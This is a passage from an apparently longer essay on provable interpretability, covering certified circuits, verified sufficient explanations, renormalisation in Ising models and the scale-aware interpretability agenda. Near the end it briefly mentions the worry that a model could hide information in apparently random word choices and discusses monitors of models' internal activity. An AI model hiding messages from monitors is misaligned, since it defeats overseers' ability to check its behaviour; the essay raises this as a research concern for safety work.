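The part keeps its majority as long as this is above one half. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9,

log(0.55) / log(0.9) ≈ 5.67

so r = 5. As a check, 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and a part with 95 per cent of the votes keeps at least 0.95 − 1 + 0.59 = 0.54. With six edits, the guaranteed share would be only 0.48.

This calculation also exposes a gap in the theorem. Anani and colleagues state that the decision about every certified part stays the same on the edited dataset, but their proof shows only that the part keeps a majority. Including it again requires 95 per cent of the votes, and after five edits only 54 per cent are guaranteed. A new run of the whole procedure could therefore abstain on the part and drop it from the circuit.

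Anani and colleagues estimate the vote shares from 1,000 random subsets and correct for the thousands of decisions they make at once, so the certificate holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. Because they compute each image's scores once and reuse them, the full procedure took only 2.4 seconds for a class of images, compared with 1.0 second for a single search.

A larger radius requires deleting more data. The image experiments used p = 0.6, which gives r = 1, so the certificate covers a change to one image out of 50. The GPT-2 small experiments reached radii of up to 59 on tasks with 100 prompts, using p = 0.99. Each run then keeps one prompt on average, and the probability that it keeps none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Such a radius gives little information about searches that use a normal amount of data. More data helps, and with 1,000 images per class, circuits with a radius of 59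 still outperformed ordinary ones on all five image datasets.

### Stable circuits and faithful ones

Anani and colleagues also found that abstaining made circuits smaller and more accurate. They searched for a circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier, then set everything outside the circuit to zero. The table shows the best accuracy across all circuit sizes and the share of the network's channels in the circuit at that size.

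| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Size, ordinary | Size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| Blurred images | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| Unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| Images chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |

These results show that the circuits carry over to new kinds of images, but they are not evidence of faithfulness. Each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 per cent. In the last row, the circuits are right on 94 per cent of images and the model on only 7 per cent, so they disagree on at least 87 per cent. The circuits therefore can't explain why the model fails on those images.

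The same problem arises in their circuit for digital watches. The certified neurons respond to watch faces and dials. The method abstained on neurons that respond to hands and wrists, and the circuit became 34 per cent smaller and considerably more accurate. Anani and colleagues call such neurons spurious. But if the model uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful explanation has to include those neurons, and someone auditing the model would want to know about that reliance on wrists.

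The gains also depend on the set-up. With two other ways of scoring channels, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet by only one or two points, and on a vision transformer the best accuracies differed by about two points at most. In GPT-2 small, ordinary and certified circuits both had perfect accuracy on the standard tasks, but the certified ones were much smaller. For indirect object identification, they kept 13 per cent of the edges, compared with 30 per cent for the ordinary circuits. The researchers chose p and τ for each language task based on the results, which gave the certified circuits an advantage.

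More generally, the certificate covers only the search, so a search that ignored the data and always returned the same parts would receive one. Researchers therefore have to test the certified circuit against the model separately, preferably on inputs the model gets wrong as well as those it gets right.

### Inputs proved sufficient in a smaller network

Verification takes less compute if the verifier can work on a coarser version of the network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use this idea for explanations stated in pixels. They call a set of pixels sufficient if, with those pixels fixed, the model predicts the same class however the others change within a small radius. The search starts with all pixels fixed and tries to free them one at a time, with one verifier call per pixel. Fixing more pixels never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the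 search always ends at a subset-minimal explanation.

Bassan and colleagues speed up these proofs by merging neurons that behave alike, such as neurons in the same layer whose outputs are all close to 1. The smaller network replaces the neurons' exact values with a range that contains them, so its output is also a range, which always contains the original network's output. This relation is looser than causal abstraction, which requires the coarse and fine models to give the same result.

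Here is a small network adapted from one of their examples. It has three inputs between 0 and 1, three hidden neurons and a score for each of two classes:

h₁ = h₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃

h₃ = x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃

score 1 = 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃

score 2 = h₁ + h₂ + 5h₃ + 10

For the input (0, 1, 1), the scores are 15 and 46, so the network predicts class 2. If x₂ and x₃ stay fixed and x₁ varies, h₁ and h₂ lie between 3 and 5, and h₃ lies between 6 and 7. In this example, we merge neurons by replacing their separate ranges with one range that covers them all, so merging all three gives each the range from 3 to 7.

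| Inputs held fixed | Neurons merged | Score 1 | Score 2 | Proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ and x₃ | None | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | Yes |
| x₂ and x₃ | All three | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Yes |
| x₃ | None | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Yes |
| x₃ | All three | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | No |
| x₃ | h₁ and h₂ | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Yes |

In the second row, the lowest possible value of score 2 is above the highest possible value of score 1. The original scores lie inside these ranges, so class 2 must also win in the original network. Any set of inputs that is sufficient for the merged network is therefore sufficient for the original.

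The converse fails in the fourth row. Fixing x₃ is sufficient, and the ranges overlap only because merging widened them. Splitting h₃ off again, a step called refinement, narrows the ranges enough to prove this and reduces the explanation from two inputs to one.

Ranges can be too wide even without merging. If all three inputs vary, score 1 lies between 0 and 22 and score 2 between 10 and 55. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. But score 2 minus score 1 is 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 19x₃ + 10, which is never below 10, so class 2 wins on every input and no input has to be fixed. The comparison of ranges doesn't show this because it doesn't account for both scores depending on the same inputs. A verifier with loose bounds can therefore return an explanation that is correct but larger than necessary.

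Bassan and colleagues start with a merged network that has 10 per cent as many neurons as the original. When a proof fails, they look for an input that changes the merged network's prediction and try it on the original. If the original's prediction also changes, the pixel has to stay in the explanation. If not, they refine the merged network, adding another 10 per cent of the original neuron count, and try again. Given enough time, this gives the same explanation as using the original network throughout.

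The table compares the two approaches. Each size is the number of pixels still in the explanation at the time limit, which was 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

| Dataset | Total time, original network | Total time, merging and refining | Pixels at limit, original network | Pixels at limit, merging and refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 |
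| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

No single resolution did as well. On MNIST, the explanation still had 507 pixels at the time limit when the network was fixed at 10 per cent of the neurons, 286 at 50 per cent, and 373 at 90 per cent. Too little can be proved using a very coarse network, and proofs using a very fine one take too long.

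Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that test sufficiency on samples, produced sufficient explanations for at most 25 per cent of images on any dataset. The proofs took far longer than Anchors, which took about a second or less per image.

### Range, units and model size

A pixel outside a sufficient explanation may still affect the prediction. For one traffic sign, the search used the coarsest network to exclude the red ring around the edge from the explanation, and Bassan and colleagues remark that the ring does not seem very important. But the proof covers only changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, and painting the ring blue might well change the prediction. The size of an explanation also depends on the chosen radius as well as on the model. On MNIST, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012, and at a radius of zero no pixel would be needed.

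The size of an explanation also depends on the order in which the search tries the pixels. Explanations averaged 153 pixels when the search started with the pixels to which the output was least sensitive, and 231 when it went through the image in order. Each of these explanations is proven sufficient, so the proofs give no basis for preferring one over another.

A small change is harder to define for text. Bassan and colleagues tested one language model by varying the numbers that represent a sentence, assuming that small variations preserve its meaning. *RS-Del* counts edits instead. In a computer program, an edit can change one byte or a whole machine instruction, so a guarantee with a radius of five instructions differs from one with a radius of five bytes.

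Exact verification is still confined to small networks. Hadad and colleagues used models with between 8 and 72 parts, and their MNIST model had 10,479 weights. The verifier still ran out of time in 31 per cent of cases when they checked the patching robustness of CIFAR-10 circuits found by zero or mean ablation, and they excluded those cases from the results. Voting scales much better, and Anani and colleagues applied it to a graph of 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

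A certificate can carry over to finer units. Keeping a filter means keeping all the neurons in it, so if a circuit of filters is input-robust, the corresponding circuit of neurons is too, with the same region and tolerance. Its minimality does not carry over, because the model may need only some of the neurons in each filter. A circuit that keeps half the neurons of a filter has no counterpart in whole filters. Adding the missing neurons changes the circuit, which then needs a new proof unless monotonicity holds.

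## When fine detail can be discarded with bounded error

Exact proofs work for networks with thousands of weights, but large language models have billions. Physicists face a similar problem with matter, since a gram of iron contains about 10²² atoms, too many to calculate its magnetism atom by atom. They replace the atoms step by step with fewer and larger units, and adjust the forces between these units so that the large-scale behaviour stays the same. This procedure is called renormalisation. Some researchers hope to use it to identify which details of a neural network they can ignore.

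### Removing every second spin

The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising model, a long row of tiny magnets called spins. Each spin s is either +1 (up) or −1 (down) and tends to agree with its neighbours. The coupling K sets the strength of this tendency. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

e^(K · (s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …))

so arrangements in which more neighbours agree are more likely.

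Suppose we want to describe only the odd-numbered spins. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a graduate course in quantum mechanics, works through the calculation. The spin s₂ appears in only two of the products, s₁s₂ and s₂s₃. To remove it, we add up the two cases s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1:

e^(K(s₁ + s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁ + s₃)) = 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₃))

The result is 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ would make agreement more likely than disagreement by a factor of e^(2K′). It therefore has exactly the same effect as the missing spin if

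e^(2K′) = cosh 2K

which we can also write as tanh K′ = tanh² K. If the two original couplings differ, the rule is tanh K′ = tanh K₁ · tanh K₂, as *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024) derives.

Removing every second spin thus leaves another Ising chain, with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. The table shows the effect of repeating this step, starting from K = 1. The correlation is the average product of two neighbouring spins, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. It equals tanh K in a long chain.

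| Spins kept | Coupling | Correlation of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.76 |
| Every 2nd | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Every 4th | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Every 8th | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Every 16th | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Spins two places apart in the original chain have a correlation of 0.76², or 0.58, and they keep that correlation in the coarse chain, where they are neighbours. Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, show that every average that involves only the remaining spins is also unchanged. We cannot use the coarse chain alone to compute averages that involve the removed spins, because it no longer contains them.

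The coupling fails the same-answer requirement because it is 1 at one resolution and 0.66 at the next. But it satisfies the translation requirement, with zero error for the remaining spins. Keeping K = 1 for the coarse chain to satisfy the same-answer requirement would give a predicted correlation of 0.76 instead of 0.58.

### The same step in two dimensions

The calculation is more complicated in two dimensions. Suppose each square of a large chessboard holds a spin coupled to its four neighbours, and we remove the spins on the white squares. The sum over each removed spin depends on four other spins, and no single coupling can reproduce it. Erdmenger and colleagues list the three couplings required between the remaining spins. The last column gives their values for K = 0.441.

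| Coupling between | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest remaining spins | ¼ ln cosh 4K | 0.275 |
| Spins on opposite sides of a removed one | ⅛ ln cosh 4K | 0.137 |
| All four spins around a removed one | ⅛ ln cosh 4K − ½ ln cosh 2K | −0.036 |

The original lattice had only pairwise couplings, but the coarse one has an interaction among four spins. The next step is harder because the spins we want to remove are now coupled to each other, so we can no longer sum over them one at a time. Each further step adds more couplings over longer distances, and no finite list of them is strictly consistent.

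Physicists therefore drop some of the couplings and accept an error. They can judge the error by calculating the critical coupling, above which the spins line up across the whole lattice. Its value is 0.441 in Lars Onsager's exact solution of the two-dimensional model.

| Treatment of the extra couplings | Critical coupling |
|---|---|
| Drop both | None |
| Drop the four-spin coupling and add the second coupling to the first (Maris and Kadanoff) | 0.507 |
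| Drop the four-spin coupling and assume that the other two are weak (Wilson) | 0.398 |
| Exact solution | 0.441 |

The two better approximations are wrong by 15 and 10 per cent. Dropping both extra couplings makes the remaining one shrink at every step, whatever its initial value, so the simplified lattice never lines up. The discarded terms were smaller than the one that remained, but without them the approximation misses the most important large-scale fact about the system.

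Physicists call a quantity relevant if small changes in it grow as the description becomes coarser, and irrelevant if they shrink. Relevant quantities have to stay in the description. In Maris and Kadanoff's approximation, a coupling of exactly 0.507 stays the same at every step. If the coupling starts slightly away from this value, the difference grows by about 45 per cent per step, so the coupling is relevant.

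### Scale-aware interpretability

In February 2026 Greenspan and colleagues proposed scale-aware interpretability, a research agenda that would apply these ideas to neural networks. An analyst would have to specify several things before discarding anything. The table compares the Ising chain with an invented audit of a language model.

| Ingredient | Ising chain | Audit of a language model |
|---|---|---|
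| Units | Spins | Learned features |
| Scale, which orders detail from fine to coarse | Distance along the chain | Unknown; perhaps how long a feature stays constant in a text |
| Cutoff, below which detail is discarded | Spacing of the remaining spins | The finest features the audit distinguishes |
| Observable, the behaviour to preserve | Correlations of the remaining spins | Probability of revealing a password |
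| Error budget | 0 | 0.01 |

The method should then produce a smaller set of units, rank them by relevance to the observable, and bound the influence of everything it left out. Relevance, like Woodward's conditional irrelevance, depends on the behaviour being studied, so someone auditing the model's spelling may need features that someone auditing its password security can discard.

The property that would make such a bound possible is separation of scales, the condition in which fine details can vary without materially changing coarse behaviour. Let c be the coarse variables, d the discarded details and X the observable. The guarantee that Greenspan and colleagues want has the form

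|X(c, d) − X(c, d′)| ≤ ε

for all permitted details d and d′. This is the bounded-error requirement, applied to changes inside the network that leave the coarse variables alone. They consider a probabilistic version more achievable, in which the discarded details are very unlikely to matter much, but that version could miss rare misbehaviour.

The guarantee is still a goal. Greenspan and colleagues propose, as future work, to build a toy model in which the right coarse description is known, and then a general tool for real networks. They do not claim that networks are renormalisable in physicists' strict sense.

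### Coarse-graining by the network and by the analyst

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish implicit renormalisation, which a network carries out as it learns and computes, from explicit renormalisation, which an analyst imposes afterwards. Diffusion models, which generate images, are their clearest example of implicit renormalisation. Engineers add noise to training images in stages and train a network to reverse the process. The noise destroys textures and edges before the overall composition, so the noise level supplies a scale. A language model has no such built-in scale, but it still has to track some things that persist for pages, such as the topic or the speaker, and others that change with every word.

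Explicit renormalisation includes clustering neurons, keeping only the directions in which activations vary most, and training sparse autoencoders of different sizes. In each case, the analyst chooses a cutoff. In the attempt to rank single neurons, which produced mostly noise, the cutoff was probably below the finest structure the network had learned.

A resemblance between the layers of a network and the steps of renormalisation is not enough to support the agenda. Erdmenger and colleagues used KL divergence to calculate how far the distribution of states moves from the original in Ising models and in simple networks with random weights. In both, the divergence rose with each step or layer and then levelled off. But the networks were untrained, and the divergence did not reveal the critical point in either the two-dimensional lattice or the networks. They also warn that the formal analogy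 cannot explain learning, because training changes a network's weights to improve its performance, whereas in renormalisation the new couplings follow from the old ones.

Better evidence comes from a theory that makes predictions. Greenspan and colleagues describe work by Howard and others (2025) on Gaussian processes, an idealisation of very wide networks. Patterns that are too weak to learn from the available data behave like noise, so researchers can remove them from the theory if they also adjust the amount of noise it includes, much as K changes when a spin disappears. With this correction, the theory predicted how the error on many real datasets would fall with more data. However, networks in this idealised limit hardly learn the features of their own that interpretability research tries to explain.

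### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

One can test the central premise on a trained network by discarding details that seem minor and checking whether the network still behaves the same way. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this before the agenda existed, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most 10 levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one still open. The first layer seemed to calculate the nesting depth, and the second seemed to use that depth to find the right bracket.

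Friedman and colleagues simplified the lists of numbers that determine where the second layer attends. They ran the model on 1,000 training strings and kept only the directions along which these lists varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

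The simplified model seems to have lost detail about depth. The strongest directions distinguished odd depths from even ones, which may often be enough to find the right bracket in familiar strings. The procedure discarded the finer distinctions because they varied less, but the model needed them for other strings. Even with eight directions, the simplified model did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, where the original often succeeded.

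A different simplification failed in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring position, instead of spreading some attention over others. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns of familiar depth, but it was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting because the change had removed a source of the original's mistakes. An analyst relying on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy on deeper nesting.

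Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified model's predictions matched the original's more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The worst case was a head that appears to copy words from earlier in the program. When they reduced it to 16 directions, the predictions matched on 75 per cent of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61 per cent in one of the other languages. There was no such gap on Java code with deeper nesting than in training.

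These models are small, and the directions came only from familiar data. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that including unfamiliar inputs when choosing the directions might have narrowed the gap. But they also point out that a direction can matter for generalisation and still vary little, in which case the cutoff would discard it even with more data. An error bound measured on one kind of input therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

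### Small directions and leftover error

The problem is that variation and influence are different things. Suppose an activation has two parts, u, which is always 10 or −10, and v, which is always 0.1 or −0.1, with equal probabilities. If the next layer computes

output = u + 100v

then u and v influence the output equally. Yet u accounts for 99.99 per cent of the variance, so an analyst who ranks directions by variance would discard v and could be wrong by 10.

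The same mistake is possible with weights. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how strongly it amplifies signals in different directions, and a common way to compress a model is to set the smallest ones to zero. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2025) compared the matrices of pretrained transformers with random ones and found traces of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. Removing the values that departed from the random pattern did much more damage than removing those in the middle of the range. A weakly amplified direction can still matter if the activations along it are large.

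Sparse autoencoders leave an error too, since even large dictionaries do not reconstruct activations exactly. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that much of this error can be predicted linearly from the original activation. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. The effects of random noise might largely cancel out, but this error is structured, so a bound that treats it as independent noise could be far too optimistic.

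In a discussion of *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier online post by members of the same group, one of them suggested the modest improvement of modeling the error as Gaussian noise with the observed correlations, instead of reporting only its size. That would capture more of the error's structure, but it would still miss anything that correlations cannot express, such as a rule that applies only when three words occur together.

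These results don't refute the agenda, because they concern crude ways of choosing what to discard. Greenspan and colleagues would attribute such failures to the wrong scale, cutoff or notion of relevance. This is a reasonable way to improve a method, but if every failure counts only against the chosen method, no experiment can count against the general claim that a suitable one exists. The claim becomes testable when someone specifies the cutoff, observable and ε in advance.

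### Dangerously irrelevant components

A component can also shrink at every step of coarse-graining and still be indispensable. Physicists call such components dangerously irrelevant. A standard illustration is a formula for the energy of a magnet with magnetisation m:

energy = −m² + u·m⁴

The magnet settles where the energy is lowest, at m² = 1/(2u). If u = 0.5, the magnetisation is 1. If u falls to 0.005, the magnetisation rises to 10, and if u is zero, the energy has no lowest point and the formula gives an infinite magnetisation. Treating u as zero therefore gives a worse result as u gets smaller, even though dropping it seems more natural.

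Greenspan and colleagues include this among the ways their approach could fail, though they give no example from a neural network. They propose choosing observables that would expose the problem, which requires knowing which large-scale behaviour to watch. In the magnet, an analyst who tracked only the energy near m = 0 would see no harm in dropping u, while one who tracked the magnetisation would notice the harm immediately.

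### Networks without an obvious scale

Physicists can naturally order detail by distance, and most forces act mainly between neighbours. Networks have no such obvious order. Two tokens can be close in a sentence, in meaning or in the activations they produce, and an attention head can connect tokens that are pages apart. If an analyst groups units that do not belong together, the result may resemble the two-dimensional lattice, where coarse-graining creates ever more couplings.

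Greenspan and colleagues accept that finding the right scale will be largely a matter of experiment. They draw some encouragement from physics, where many different procedures lead to the same coarse theory. But in one of their own examples, the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical point, the coarse theory is consistent in two sets of variables and much easier to interpret in one of them. The model can be described equivalently in terms of spins or particles called fermions, and a smoothing procedure that involves only neighbours in the fermion description becomes non-local when translated into spins. Nobody knows which variables would make the coarse theory of a neural network easier to interpret.

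A reader of *Renormalization Redux* also objected that the approach seems to assume a fairly uniform network. The reader imagined having complete chemical data about a tiger, divided into small cubes of space. Averaging over the cubes might give the tiger's temperature, but it is hard to see how it would reveal that it has a liver. The reply compared networks to semiconductors, which are regular crystals with scattered impurities. Physicists can treat the nearest impurities individually and average over the distant ones. For a given behaviour, an analyst might likewise describe a few circuits exactly and average over the rest of the network.

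This division of labour is attractive, but it works only if the components treated as background remain unimportant. An analyst could easily have averaged away the backup heads for indirect object identification, which took over only when researchers disabled the name movers.

### Rare behaviour and the move away from complete explanations

The most serious objection for safety is that rare, dangerous behaviour may depend on the detail that a coarse description omits. Greenspan and colleagues worry, for example, that a model could hide information in apparently random word choices. They see this as a reason to pursue the agenda, since even weak scale separation would limit how much dangerous behaviour could hide in small components. A bound that covers every permitted detail would provide that limit, but an average over ordinary inputs would not, and Friedman and colleagues' results suggest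 how far the two can differ. Greenspan and colleagues concede that worst-case guarantees may be unachievable in some settings.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described this change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now prioritizes work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal less about what they are doing.

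The new priorities also include describing how models think at different levels of abstraction, so it still matters what a coarse description may omit. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A bound on what such a translation can miss would be valuable even without a complete explanation of the model.
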